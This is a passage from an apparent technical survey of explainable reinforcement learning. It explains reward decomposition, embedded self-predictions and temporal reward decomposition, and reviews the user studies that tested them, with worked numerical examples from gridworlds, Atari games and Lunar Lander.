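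The stairs bar shows only part of the effect of the stairs, though it is easy to misread as the whole. The risk of falling lowers the value of going up from 8.1 to 4.68, a loss of 3.42, and the stairs bar shows 1.8 of that. The other 1.62 comes from the chance that the robot will miss the prize by falling, which is counted under the prize, as in the belief map.

The labels also matter, because the bar is 1.8 whether it represents the toll or the penalty for falling. A visitor can tell which it is only if the designer has given the two different names.

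An agent trained to play the Atari game Gopher is a less artificial example. In the game, a farmer protects carrots from a gopher that tunnels up from below. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave the agent a reward of 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one state the agent only moved left, although it could have moved left and struck at the same time.

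| Action | Gopher | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Left and strike | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

Striking immediately has a slightly higher expected reward for filling holes, but moving left has a much higher expected reward from the gopher. The gopher reward is the sufficient reason for moving left, and the hole-filling reward is the critical drawback. Lu and colleagues suggest that the agent is getting into position to earn both rewards with a later strike. The bars alone don't show this plan, which they infer from the next frames and from pictures of what the agent attends to.

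### Which next action to learn from

All of this assumes that the parts are correct, and not every way of learning them makes them so. The three learning rules that Juozapaitis and colleagues compare share one update:

Qc(s,a) ← Qc(s,a) + α [ rc + γ Qc(s′,a′) − Qc(s,a) ]

Here rc is the reward of type c just received. The rules differ only in a′, the action they use in the next state.

| Rule | Next action a′ | What Qc estimates |
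|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for type c alone | The most reward of type c the agent could get if no other type counted |
| drSARSA | The action the agent takes next in training, including random ones | Reward of type c while the agent is still exploring |
| drQ | The action with the highest total over all types | Reward of type c when the agent acts greedily |

Van Seijen and colleagues designed the hybrid reward architecture (HRA) in 2017 to speed up learning. Russell and Zimdars proposed the drSARSA rule in 2003 for several learners that share one reward. The update behind drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) also came from work on groups of agents.

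HRA's rule can add the values of futures that cannot happen together. If the robot can turn round at the foot of the stairs and the risk of falling drops to 15%, the best action there for the prize alone is to climb, which is worth 0.85 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.65. For falls alone, the best action is to turn back, which is worth zero. HRA adds the two, so going up from the junction appears to be worth 0.9 × (7.65 + 0) = 6.885. This is more than the 6.561 for going down, so the robot goes up.

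Once the robot gets there, climbing is worth 7.65 − 1.5 = 6.15. Turning back is worth slightly more, 0.9 × 6.885 = 6.197, because it leads to a junction whose value is too high. The robot therefore keeps turning back and going up again, and never collects a prize.

With drQ, both parts use the same next action. Climbing has the best total at the foot of the stairs, so going up is worth 6.885 for the prize and −1.35 for falls, or 5.535 in total. The robot correctly goes down. Compared with going up, this changes the prize part by −0.324 and the falls part by +1.35, so this time the bars show a real trade-off. The robot accepts a slightly lower expected prize to avoid the risk of falling.

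The fault in drSARSA is milder. With the original risk of 20%, a greedy robot at the foot of the stairs turns back and never falls. If it picks an action at random on one training step in ten, however, it climbs about one time in twenty, and its value for falls after going up is about −0.09 instead of zero. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that exploring less does not solve the problem, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn them.

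Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that if the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, each part Qc that drQ learns converges with probability one to the reward of type c under the optimal policy. Older proofs of convergence for the total do not carry over to the parts, because the greedy action keeps changing early in training, which changes the quantity that each part is supposed to estimate. Once the totals are accurate enough, the greedy action stops changing and the parts can converge.

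This reasoning needs some care when two actions are equally good overall. If they earn different types of reward, the correct split of the value depends on which one the agent takes, much as the belief maps did in the three-state chain. The proof also does not cover neural networks, which most agents in this line of research use.

### The agent that walked into a wall

Cliffworld is a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasure chests. The agent loses 10 points for entering a cliff, and gains 10 for gold and 15 for the better chest. The run ends when the agent enters a cliff, the monster's cell or a treasure cell. The best policy goes around and along the cliffs to the better chest.

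Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents with all three rules, using simple one-layer networks. The drQ and drSARSA agents learned the best policy. The HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure, moved right into the wall, and stayed there until time ran out.

Splitting its Q-values by reward type shows why. Its treasure values were about the same as the other agents', but the HRA agent also predicted gold after every action except moving up, which ends the run. Its gold values assume that it leaves the treasure and goes to collect the gold, while its treasure values assume that it takes the treasure on the next step. Walking into the wall therefore appears to keep both rewards available, and at a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a treasure worth 15 by one step lowers its value by only 0.15. The same is true at every later step, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

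This example shows that an explanation can be faithful and still wrong. The bars correctly showed that the imaginary gold determined the agent's choice, but they were a badly wrong forecast of what the agent would collect.

Cliffworld is small enough to calculate the true Q-values for each type of reward exactly, so the learned values could be checked against them. By the end of training, the values from drQ and drSARSA almost matched the true ones, but HRA's were very different. However, the networks had a separate input for each cell of the grid, so they worked almost like tables. The check is therefore weak evidence about larger networks that have to generalise between states.

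### What steers the lunar lander

In Lunar Lander, the agent fires a main engine and two side engines to bring a spacecraft down on a pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues split the reward into eight types. Four are a penalty of 100 for crashing, a bonus of 100 for landing, and separate penalties for fuel use by the main and side engines. The other four are shaping rewards, which the designers added as hints. They encourage the agent to stay upright, touch the ground with the legs, get closer to the pad and avoid high speed.

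The drQ and drSARSA agents landed consistently. Near the pad, the minimal sufficient explanation for choosing between firing the main engine and doing nothing consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, although one would expect the risk of a crash to dominate. The researchers found the same at other decision points, where the task's real goals contributed very little.

Shaping rewards that take the safe form Ng, Harada and Russell described do not change any contrast, so once the agent has fully learned its values, the shaping bars in any comparison should add up to zero. If they don't, either the shaping does not have that form or the network's estimates are inaccurate, and a designer would want to know about either problem.

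The HRA agent never learned to land. It rose out of the frame or toppled over and crashed. Its bars showed an advantage for doing nothing over firing the engine, because doing nothing avoided the penalties for using fuel, speeding and tilting. HRA had learned each of these parts separately, and together they favoured an early crash.

The split also exposed a fault in the training software. Some types of reward, such as the penalty for speed, can only be negative, so their Q-values should never be positive. In the HRA agent some were positive and very large, an error that would have been almost impossible to spot in the total Q-value. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced it to Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights, which produced small positive values early in training. The updates then used those values as targets and amplified the error.

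They believed that only their method could reveal the dominance of the shaping rewards. That claim is too strong, since a designer could also record how much reward of each type the lander collects, or retrain it without the hints. Unlike the bars, though, neither alternative would show what the agent's present estimates contain. The two case studies show that the bars are useful to experts who built the agents themselves, but not whether anyone else would understand the bars.

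### A strategy game and 124 people

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested this on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent must choose one of the four quarters of a map and attack whatever is there. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses them when it or its allies are harmed. The agent learned six types of reward with a version of drSARSA.

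Participants predicted what the agent would attack in each of 14 decisions, then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more. A second also saw reward bars for every action, and a third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game map that most affect the agent's values. A fourth saw both. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy.

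Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the effect of saliency maps was weaker and could more easily have been chance (p = 0.086). The scoring may have slightly favoured the bars, because one of the four basic ideas that earned credit was that the agent tries to maximise its score, which is close to what a chart of predicted points shows.

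The descriptions also differed in what people had noticed.

| What participants noticed | Participants | How many had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises its score | 46 | 36 had seen reward bars |
| It considers future points | 13 | 9 had seen reward bars |
| Its fear of harming allies is exaggerated | 8 | All 8 had seen reward bars |
| It behaves differently when close to death | 15 | About 10 had seen saliency maps |

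The trained agent's bars often exaggerated the expected losses from harming allies, showing large losses even for attacks on enemies. Yet the agent never seemed to attack an ally unless it had no other option. During training, it sometimes attacked at random and hit allies, and the learning rule included the losses from these accidents in its values. The random attacks stopped after training, but the values didn't change.

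Eight people without any training in AI thus found an error in the agent's expectations that nobody could have seen by watching it play or by comparing totals. The agent had learned to expect something that would no longer happen, which is the kind of mismatch that the reviewers of belief maps wanted to see outside an engineered example. But only about one in eight of the people who saw the bars mentioned it.

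### Better descriptions, no better predictions

The prediction results were much less favourable. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and the best-performing group changed from one decision to the next. Participants made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, so the task tested whether they had learned something general from earlier explanations.

In one case the agent attacked an enemy when it could have saved an ally, which most people did not expect. Of the 19 who predicted it, 68% had seen reward bars. One of them had worked out that destroying a fort earns more points than destroying a tank.

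In another case, everyone who saw only the reward bars predicted wrongly. One of them picked the big fort with the lowest health. The correct prediction depended on how much the agent's own health mattered, and none of the six reward types was named after it. Some people who also saw the saliency maps predicted correctly by taking the agent's health into account.

Having both explanations could also hinder participants. At three of the decisions, the group with both made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. One participant with neither explanation correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen. At every decision, the extra time taken by the group with both was more than the sum of the extra times for bars and for maps. That group ran out of time 17 times,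 against 10 for the other three groups combined. At four other decisions, at least three quarters of the participants with neither explanation were right anyway.

So the bars helped people describe the agent but did not reliably help them predict its actions. Anderson and colleagues mention that 14 decisions may have been too few for people to form an accurate picture, and their game was much simpler than a commercial strategy game. More practice might narrow the gap, but the study provides no evidence that it would.

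### Telling agents apart by their priorities

Bars did better on a question closely matched to what they show. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents with different priorities and asked people recruited online to identify those priorities. In a driving game, one agent earned most for speeding up and another for keeping to the right-hand lane. In Pacman, the agents favoured ordinary pills, power pills or ghosts. For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent.

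Some participants saw reward bars with still images, and others saw short videos without bars. Within each group, the scenes came either from a random sample or from HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks out the moments when the agent's choice matters most. After exclusions, the driving game had 127 participants and Pacman had 159.

Reward bars improved the answers in both games, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 for driving and below 0.001 for Pacman. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only without bars. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars gave no significant overall gain, although it seemed to help when an agent's priorities were close together. For a driver that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of answers were right with both, 44% with bars and random scenes, and at most 26% with videos alone. The uncertainty ranges for the two higher figures overlap considerably.

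These are the strongest results in favour of reward bars, but the task suited the bars unusually well. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that a participant who has to decide whether an agent gives more weight to pills or ghosts can look for the longer bar. For Pacman, they also worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which are what the bars display, so the bars were to some extent bound to agree with the answers.

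Another problem is the agents' learning rule, HRA. Juozapaitis and colleagues had shown three years earlier that its parts can correspond to futures that never happen. Septon and colleagues checked that the driving agent performed as well as an ordinary one, but an agent can perform well even when the parts are wrong. The bars showed numbers that the agents used to choose their actions, and may well have reflected the agents' priorities, but they were not reliable forecasts of the rewards each agent would collect.

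In the driving game, participants' confidence and satisfaction were about the same with and without the bars, so asking them whether the explanation helped would have missed the improvement in their answers.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses a similar task without reward bars. Participants use four other kinds of explanation to work out which goal a Ms. Pacman agent has, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. Labeled reward bars would have named the goal. Asking people to predict new decisions would be a harder and fairer test, and Anderson and colleagues found no reliable gain on that task.

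### Robots, water tanks and bluffing

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) later applied the split outside games, in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*. Their simulated robot arm had to pick up coloured cubes in a set order and leave bowls alone. It received one type of reward for picking the right shape and another for picking colours in the right order.

With a one-step foil, a robot's reasons for moving can be ambiguous. If several objects lie to the left of the gripper, moving left could lead to any of them. Lu and colleagues therefore made each action a complete attempt to pick something up at a chosen point, which gives "Why this cube rather than that one?" a definite meaning. The robot chose correctly about 91% of the time, against about 88% for an ordinary Q-learner, so splitting the reward did not reduce accuracy.

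In one scene, the robot chose a blue cube worth 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape over a red cube worth 0.017 and 0.745. The differences are +0.540 for colour and −0.229 for shape. Both objects are cubes and earn the same shape reward when the robot picks them up, so the difference in shape value must come from what the robot expects to pick up later or from an error in its estimates. It would therefore be wrong to say that the robot chose the blue cube for its colour despite its shape.

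Lu and colleagues passed such figures to ChatGPT, which answered questions about them in plain language. Their published example gives the difference for shape as −0.279 instead of −0.229, and a difference in another comparison has the wrong sign. ChatGPT's answer about the two cubes was still sensible. Readers can catch such errors by checking whether the differences add up to the Q-value contrast.

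Language models have since taken over part of the designer's work. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. A language model rewrites the reward code so that it outputs each component separately. Here the components are the errors in two water levels and a penalty for abrupt changes. The system then runs a simulation and adds up each component over time. In one example, the agent first reduced the error in one tank and later worked on both.

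Unlike the 2019 method, this works on an agent that has already finished training. The drawback, which also came up with belief maps, is that the simulation shows what would happen rather than what the agent had learned to expect. Kim and colleagues found that, with GPT-4.1, the system chose the right tool for about 97% of questions. They judged the explanations themselves only by looking at examples.

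Changing a part's weight is a direct way to test whether it matters to the agent. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) did this in *Strategy Masking* with the card game Coup, in which players may lie about their cards. Their agent learned separate values for winning, for successful lies, for catching other players' lies and for tricking them into false accusations. During training, it chose actions using only the value for winning. The researchers then added the value for lying to the total at different weights, and the agent played 5,000 games at each weight.

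With a weight of 1 on the value for lying, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies, and it won less often as the weight rose further. With negative weights it almost stopped lying and won nearly as often as before. The value for lying therefore influenced the agent's choices, and changing its weight shifted them in the expected direction.

The numbers are less trustworthy after such a change, because the agent learned its value for lying while playing only to win, and a new weight alters how it will play later in the game. Keane and colleagues prove that the weighted total converges in a table-based version of their method, but they say the proof does not cover reward types that had a weight of zero in training, as lying did in this experiment.

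The 2019 method remains the usual starting point for splitting a reward. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey of AI in radio systems, presents drQ and the 2019 paper's two kinds of explanation as the way to do it. Saulières lists six works that combine the split with another method.

### Where, when and what has no name

One reason to combine methods is that a bar doesn't show which parts of the current state it depends on. The gopher bar favours moving left, but this could be because of the gopher's position, the farmer's or something else on the screen. Lu and colleagues (2024) call this a limit on the practical value of the bars. When they used a standard technique to find what affected the agent's Q-value for filling holes, it highlighted the scoreboard, which changes because of the reward but doesn't cause it.

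Their own method learns a mask for each type of reward, which keeps the parts of the image needed to predict that reward and hides the rest. When given the masked images, the agent made the same choice as before about 85% of the time in Gopher but only about 66% in Ms. Pacman. A simpler version reached 88% in Ms. Pacman, but its masks explained little because they left most of the image visible and closely resembled one another. They judged the masks by eye and did not test them on users.

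Bars also leave out where the rewards arise. A prize bar of zero could mean that neither action leads to a prize, or that each leads to a different prize of the same value. Erwig and colleagues avoided this by giving every fruit its own reward type. That works with eight fruits, but giving every place its own type makes the list of types as long as a belief map. Keane and colleagues also found that more reward types required a larger network.

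The split also leaves out timing. The robot's prize bar of +0.081 combines a certain prize on the fifth step with a likely one on the third, without separating the effect of the delay from that of the risk. Ruggeri and colleagues extend the split to show when the agent expects each type of reward.

The hardest omission to repair is a reason the designer never made into a type of reward. In the strategy game, the agent's health affected its choices through the points it could still win or lose, so health had no bar of its own. People who had only the bars failed to predict a choice that depended on health. Similarly, a self-driving car might keep away from lorries because they hide the road ahead, but its bars would show only a lower expected crash penalty, with nothing about lorries or visibility. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which components they would find meaningful and building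 the reward from those. This could give the bars better names, but visibility would have a bar only if the designer rewarded the car for it, and that could change how the car drives.

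## Splitting the value by predicted events and by time

A designer can make a self-driving car's explanations mention visibility without rewarding the car for it. The car can learn to predict how long lorries will block its view, much as it learns to predict reward, and then compute its Q-values from that prediction and others like it. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) built agents that work this way in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*. In their design, called embedded self-prediction, the agent predicts human-chosen features of its own future, and a second learned function turns these predictions into the Q-value. The predictions used in the explanation are therefore part of the calculation that picks the action.

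### Predicting things other than reward

The predictions are general value functions, which Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2011. A general value function works like a Q-value but adds up some other quantity F in place of the reward:

Q_F(s,a) = expected value of F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ + …

Here F₁, F₂ and so on are the amounts of F at each step when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. F could be the fuel burned, or 1 whenever a lorry blocks the view and 0 otherwise. If F is one type of reward, this is the Qc of reward decomposition. If F is 1 for a single state and action and 0 for all others, this is one entry in a belief map.

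A combining function C takes the whole list of predictions and returns the Q-value:

Q(s,a) = C(Q_F(s,a))

Both parts are neural networks that learn from the same steps of experience. If a* is the greedy action in the new state s′, the predictions move towards F + γQ_F(s′,a*) and the Q-value moves towards r + γQ(s′,a*). Lin and colleagues let the second update change only the combining function. If it also changed the predictions, the output labelled "fuel" could drift towards whatever number helped to forecast the reward and no longer predict fuel.

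Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the types of reward and the combining function adds them up. Adding is not enough in Tug of War, a strategy game that Lin and colleagues built, where a player wins by destroying either of two enemy bases. Damage that would destroy one base destroys neither if it is split evenly between them, so no fixed value per point of damage can be right.

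### Sharing out the contrast

When the combining function only adds, each feature's share of the Q-value contrast is its weight times the difference between the two predictions. A function that multiplies features has no fixed weights. Lin and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan devised in 2017 to measure how much each part of an input affects a network's output. The calculation starts at the foil's predictions and moves in a straight line to those of the chosen action. At each point it measures how much a small increase in each feature would raise the Q-value, and it averages these slopes along the line:

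share of a feature = (prediction for a − prediction for b) × average slope

Suppose the value is the product of two features, the number of attacks an action leads to and the damage each attack does. The foil leads to one attack of 2 points, so its value is 1 × 2 = 2. The chosen action leads to three attacks of 1 point each, so its value is 3 × 1 = 3, and the contrast is 1. A fraction t of the way along the line from the foil's features to the chosen action's, there are 1 + 2t attacks of 2 − t points each.

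- One more attack is worth 2 − t, which averages 1.5 along the line. The chosen action has two more attacks, so their share is 2 × 1.5 = +3.
- One more point of damage per attack is worth 1 + 2t, which averages 2. The chosen action has one point less, so the share of damage is −1 × 2 = −2.

The shares always add up to the contrast, which is 1 here, because the method sums the small changes in value from one end of the line to the other.

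If the features change one at a time, their contributions depend on the order. If the number of attacks rises first, it adds 4 points, and the lower damage then subtracts 3. If the damage falls first, it subtracts 1, and the extra attacks then add 2. In this example, the shares of +3 and −2 are the averages over the two orders. They don't predict the effect of changing only one feature. With three attacks, restoring the damage to 2 points each would raise the value from 3 to 6, a gain of 3 points rather than 2.

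Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its weights, multiplied by the differences in the features, add up to the contrast. This is a weak requirement, because weights of 0 for attacks and −1 for damage also meet it (0 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 1), even though they would attribute the whole preference to the weaker attacks. Integrated gradients rule out these weights here by using the function's actual slopes. But the line passes through combinations that neither action leads to, such as two attacks of 1.5 points, and a neural network may behave oddly on inputs unlike its training inputs.

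### Cartpole, Lunar Lander and Tug of War

Forcing every decision through a list of human-chosen features could easily make an agent worse, so Lin and colleagues trained their agents ten times in each of three games and compared them with ordinary deep Q-networks. In Cartpole and Lunar Lander, the scores were statistically indistinguishable by the end of training. In Tug of War, where players buy buildings that send troops down one of two lanes, the feature-based agents did as well as the ordinary ones or better. The version with 17 features won nearly every game against the opponent it had trained on.

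One of the comparisons in Tug of War makes the method look better than it should. It uses a network with the same 17-number bottleneck but no training to predict features, and that network consistently failed to learn the game. The network without a bottleneck is a fairer comparison because it did learn the game.

The explanations often agreed with common sense. In one state the lunar lander was falling fast and turning clockwise, and the agent fired the main engine. Compared with doing nothing, most of the contrast came from the lander's speed. Compared with the left engine, which would have made it turn faster, the prediction of a safe landing was enough by itself to outweigh every drawback. (Lin and colleagues adapted the minimal sufficient explanations of reward decomposition for this.)

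Other explanations exposed mistakes. With the cart near the right edge of its track, the Cartpole agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. Lin and colleagues then reversed every measurement, which put the cart near the left edge. The agent should have pushed right, but it pushed left again, this time mainly to keep the pole upright. It had apparently not learned how dangerous the left edge was.

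In Tug of War, an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent had enough money to stop a large attack in the bottom lane, but it bought only one building there and lost the game. The explanation showed that the agent expected a better defence from buying more buildings, but the damage it expected to do later in the top lane outweighed this.

These explanations showed where the mistakes were but not how they arose. Lin and colleagues presumed that the Cartpole agent had rarely met such situations in training. After further analysis, they thought the strategy agent's training opponent had probably never beaten it with an attack like this one. They interpreted all the examples themselves and left tests with users for later.

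### The conditions for convergence

The design is circular, because the agent's choices depend on its predictions, which are about its own choices. Lin and colleagues prove that learning can still succeed in a version that stores both parts in tables, provided the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. This version rounds the predictions so that they point to a finite number of cells, each holding one Q-value.

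The most demanding condition, Bellman sufficiency, requires the features to distinguish any two choices that need different values. If the robot at the junction predicted only the number of prizes, a safe route and a risky one could get the same prediction and would then have to share a Q-value. The condition must hold for every prediction the agent could make while learning, including bad early ones.

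The agent also learns from a frozen copy of its tables, which it replaces every K updates. For any margin of error, some K is large enough that the policy converges to the best policy with probability one and the predictions end up within that margin of their true values. Lin and colleagues left open whether the same holds when K is 1, which would match the result for ordinary Q-learning.

The proof assumes the best policy is unique, so ties need the same care as in reward decomposition. It also does not cover neural networks, which all the agents in the experiments used.

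### How far to trust the features

The agent computes the Q-value from the predictions alone, so the predicted features certainly contribute to the choice. Van der Waa and colleagues instead simulated the future when a user asked a question. The agent doesn't use this simulation when it acts, so the simulated events may not have contributed to its choice.

The combining function may still be hard to understand. In Tug of War, it is a four-layer network with up to 131 inputs. A share shows how much a feature counted but not why. For example, in one state where the lunar lander had almost touched down, the agent preferred firing the left engine to doing nothing, even though the landing prediction counted against this choice. Lin and colleagues suggested that landing faster can sometimes earn less reward, but they allowed that the share might be arbitrary.

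A simpler function would be easier to read. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) uses a linear or quadratic function, so each feature or pair of features has a visible weight. In Taxi, the weights identified having the passenger on board as a subgoal. However, the function works on features of the present state and supplies shaping rewards during training. Its weights therefore help explain how the designers guided the agent, but are less direct evidence of why it chose a particular action.

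The predictions can also be wrong without affecting the agent's choices. Suppose the robot always predicts half the true number of falls, so it predicts 0.09 discounted falls for going up instead of 0.18. If the combining function subtracts 20 per fall instead of 10, it still takes away 1.8, and the Q-value of 4.68 remains correct. The robot would act perfectly while telling visitors that the stairs are half as dangerous as they are, so a high score is not evidence that the features are accurate.

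Lin and colleagues checked accuracy separately by simulating what followed each action, and found that the errors were small by the end of training. They tested states that the agents reached in their own play, so the results are weaker evidence of accuracy in unusual situations. In one example, the agent with 131 features predicted a negative number of surviving troops. Lin and colleagues proposed preventing negative outputs, which would rule out impossible values but might not correct the underlying error.

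Visibility would now have its own bar in the car's explanations, but the bar might be close to zero. If the car also predicts crashes, the combining function may use that prediction instead of visibility, even if the car predicts a crash because its view is blocked.

### Reward at each step

A general value function adds up a feature over the whole future, so it loses the timing, as a belief map does. Towers and colleagues keep the timing and leave out the events. Their method, temporal reward decomposition, makes the agent predict the expected reward at each of the next N steps, with one last entry for everything later:

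Q(s,a) = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + … + γᴺ⁻¹E[r_N] + everything later

E is the expected value. The sum equals the Q-value exactly, for the same reason as in reward decomposition. The entries for the robot in the building with the stairs are as follows.

| Step | Up | Down | Down minus up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.8 | 0 | +1.8 |
| 3 | +6.48 | 0 | −6.48 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | +6.561 | +6.561 |
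| Total | 4.68 | 6.561 | +1.881 |

The small prize bar of +0.081 is the difference between two large amounts, which the table shows separately as 6.48 on the third step and 6.561 on the fifth. In the second building, which has no stairs, going up has only one entry, 4.68 on the third step, so a reader can also use the lists to tell the two buildings apart.

They don't distinguish the fall from the toll, because both lower the value by 1.8 on the second step. They also can't show that 6.48 comes from an 80% chance of a prize of 10, since a guaranteed prize of 8 would give the same number. Like a belief map, they don't show that a fall and a prize never happen on the same climb.

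The agent learns the list for one state by shifting the next state's list down one place. At the foot of the stairs, the robot's list begins with −2 and 7.2. From the junction, both rewards are one step further away, so the learning rule moves them down one place and multiplies them by 0.9, giving −1.8 and 6.48. The reward for the first step, here zero, fills the empty place at the top, and the last two entries are merged at the bottom. Towers and colleagues found that training on the total alone did not produce the right list, as one might expect, since many lists have the same total.

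### Retraining Atari agents

An existing agent needs a larger output layer and some retraining. Towers and colleagues started from agents that already played Atari games well. They trained a new network with N + 1 outputs for each action, first for a million steps on the old agent's recorded play and then for four million steps in the game. A penalty for departing from the old agent's choices kept the new network similar to the old agent.

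| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores are for lists of 25 steps. They come from one training run per game, and the new agents had extra training. The results therefore show that the method need not harm performance, but they don't show that it improves performance. Training ran about 10% slower.

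The retrained agent adds up its list to get each Q-value and picks the action with the highest, so the list is faithful to that agent's choices. Towers (2025) suggests in the doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* that the new agent can either replace the original or serve to explain it. The second use is riskier because the original never learned a list and, although the two agents have similar Q-values, it may have expected rewards at different times. Milani and colleagues described the same weakness in explanations taken from an imitation of an agent.

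Towers and colleagues predicted 40 steps ahead in their examples. In a scene from Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits the time it needs between shots. It placed the first two rewards at definite steps and spread the later ones over several. The training software limits each reward to between −1 and 1, so where the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, an expected reward of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a reward. The network's predictions sometimes fall outside this range. One prediction for Breakout in Towers's thesis was 1.03, which can't be a probability.

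In Seaquest, a submarine game, they compared firing with doing nothing. Firing brought a reward sooner. Doing nothing brought a similar reward a little later, presumably because the agent would fire on one of the next steps, and after that the two lists were almost the same. With their discount factor of 0.99, a one-step delay lowers a reward's value by only 1%, so the Q-value contrast would be tiny. The lists show that the choice affects when the reward comes but has no lasting effect on how much the agent expects to collect.

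The list is less useful when rewards are far away. If the first reward is 60 steps away, a 40-step list contains only zeros and a lump sum at the end, which is the original Q-value. Grouping several steps into each entry extends the range but makes the timing less exact.

### What people made of the lists

Reading a chart of 40 expected rewards takes some knowledge of reinforcement learning, so Towers had the language model GPT-4o summarise each list in a sentence. Some of the summaries overstated the agent's confidence. In one Breakout example, the summary called breaking a brick likely, "with a high level of confidence", when the highest expected reward was 0.27, or about a one-in-four chance of breaking one at that step.

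*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* tested the summaries, together with the charts, on 100 people. Participants chose from four possible Ms. Pacman goals and were right 34.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. About half of the answers were right for the agent that lost points for staying alive, the only one with negative rewards, but accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance. With videos of what the agent had done in similar situations, participants were right 53.0% of the time.

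Participants' confidence in answers based on the summaries was a poor predictor of accuracy. They were right 36.9% of the time when confident and 32.6% when neutral. They rated the summaries as the hardest to understand of the four kinds of explanation, although only the videos led to more right answers. The test was about an agent's overall goal, so it doesn't show whether comparing two lists helps people understand a single choice.

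### Events with dates

Ruggeri and colleagues later combined events and timing by splitting general value functions by step, which gives a separate prediction of each event at each future step. For the robot, these would be a 20% chance of a fall on the second step and an 80% chance of the prize on the third, compared with a certain prize on the fifth if it goes down. But this method learns the predictions separately from the Q-values, so the agent's choice doesn't necessarily depend on them, whereas in embedded self-prediction it does.

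The simulations in TalkToAgent also show the type of reward and when it arrives, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real applications may not always have a simulator.

### Why the agent expects a fall

None of these methods explains why the agent expects a particular event. The robot may predict a fall because the stairs are steep or because they have no handrail, and its predictions would look the same either way. The network that produces these predictions can be as opaque as the one that produced the original Q-value.

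Towers and colleagues used heat maps to try to show which parts of the screen individual predictions depended on. In one Breakout scene, the reward expected on the next step depended mainly on the ball, while the reward expected 40 steps later depended more on the bricks. This makes sense because the remaining bricks matter more in the long run. In a scene near the end of a game, however, the ball mattered more for the distant reward, and the researchers could not explain why.

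*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) offers a more exact way to connect predictions to the present state. A Shapley value is a feature's average effect over every order in which the features could be added, like the average over two orders in the example of attacks and damage. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates a feature's effect on the return the agent gets from its effect on the return the agent predicts. The distinction matters for the robot that has not climbed the stairs since the owner fitted a handrail. Its prediction for going up is 4.68 with or without the handrail, so the handrail's share of that prediction is zero, even though the handrail makes the climb safer.

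These shares divide up a total value. A designer could apply the same calculation to the predicted number of falls to learn which parts of the scene that prediction depends on. The result would still not identify the climbs in training that led the robot to predict a fall.

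## A direct test of Q-value explanations: the MiniGrid study of experiential explanations

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Mansi and colleagues, 2022) describes a user who expects an agent to go up, which looks like the shorter way to its goal, but sees it go down. The researchers grant that it would be correct to answer that going down has the higher expected return, but they call this "not information that a user can easily act upon". A user who learned instead that the upper route passes close to some stairs could block the stairs off without touching the agent's software.

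The researchers gave some participants a comparison of the agent's Q-values and others experiential explanations, to see which group did better.

### One predictor for each source of reward

The new explanations come from influence predictors, which are separate models trained alongside the agent. Each predictor covers one source of reward, such as the goal or the stairs. Training repeats three steps.

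1. The agent acts as usual, following its own policy.
2. Each predictor receives a copy of what happened, but with its own version of the reward. If the reward came from the predictor's source, it gets the size without the sign, so a penalty of −10 becomes +10. Otherwise it gets zero.
3. The predictor stores this copy in its own memory and learns from samples of that memory.

If c is the source of reward, each update moves the prediction U_c(s,a) towards

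|r_c| + γ max U_c(s′,a′)

Apart from the absolute value, this is ordinary Q-learning with one type of reward. A high value means that the agent can reach a lot of reward or penalty from source c.

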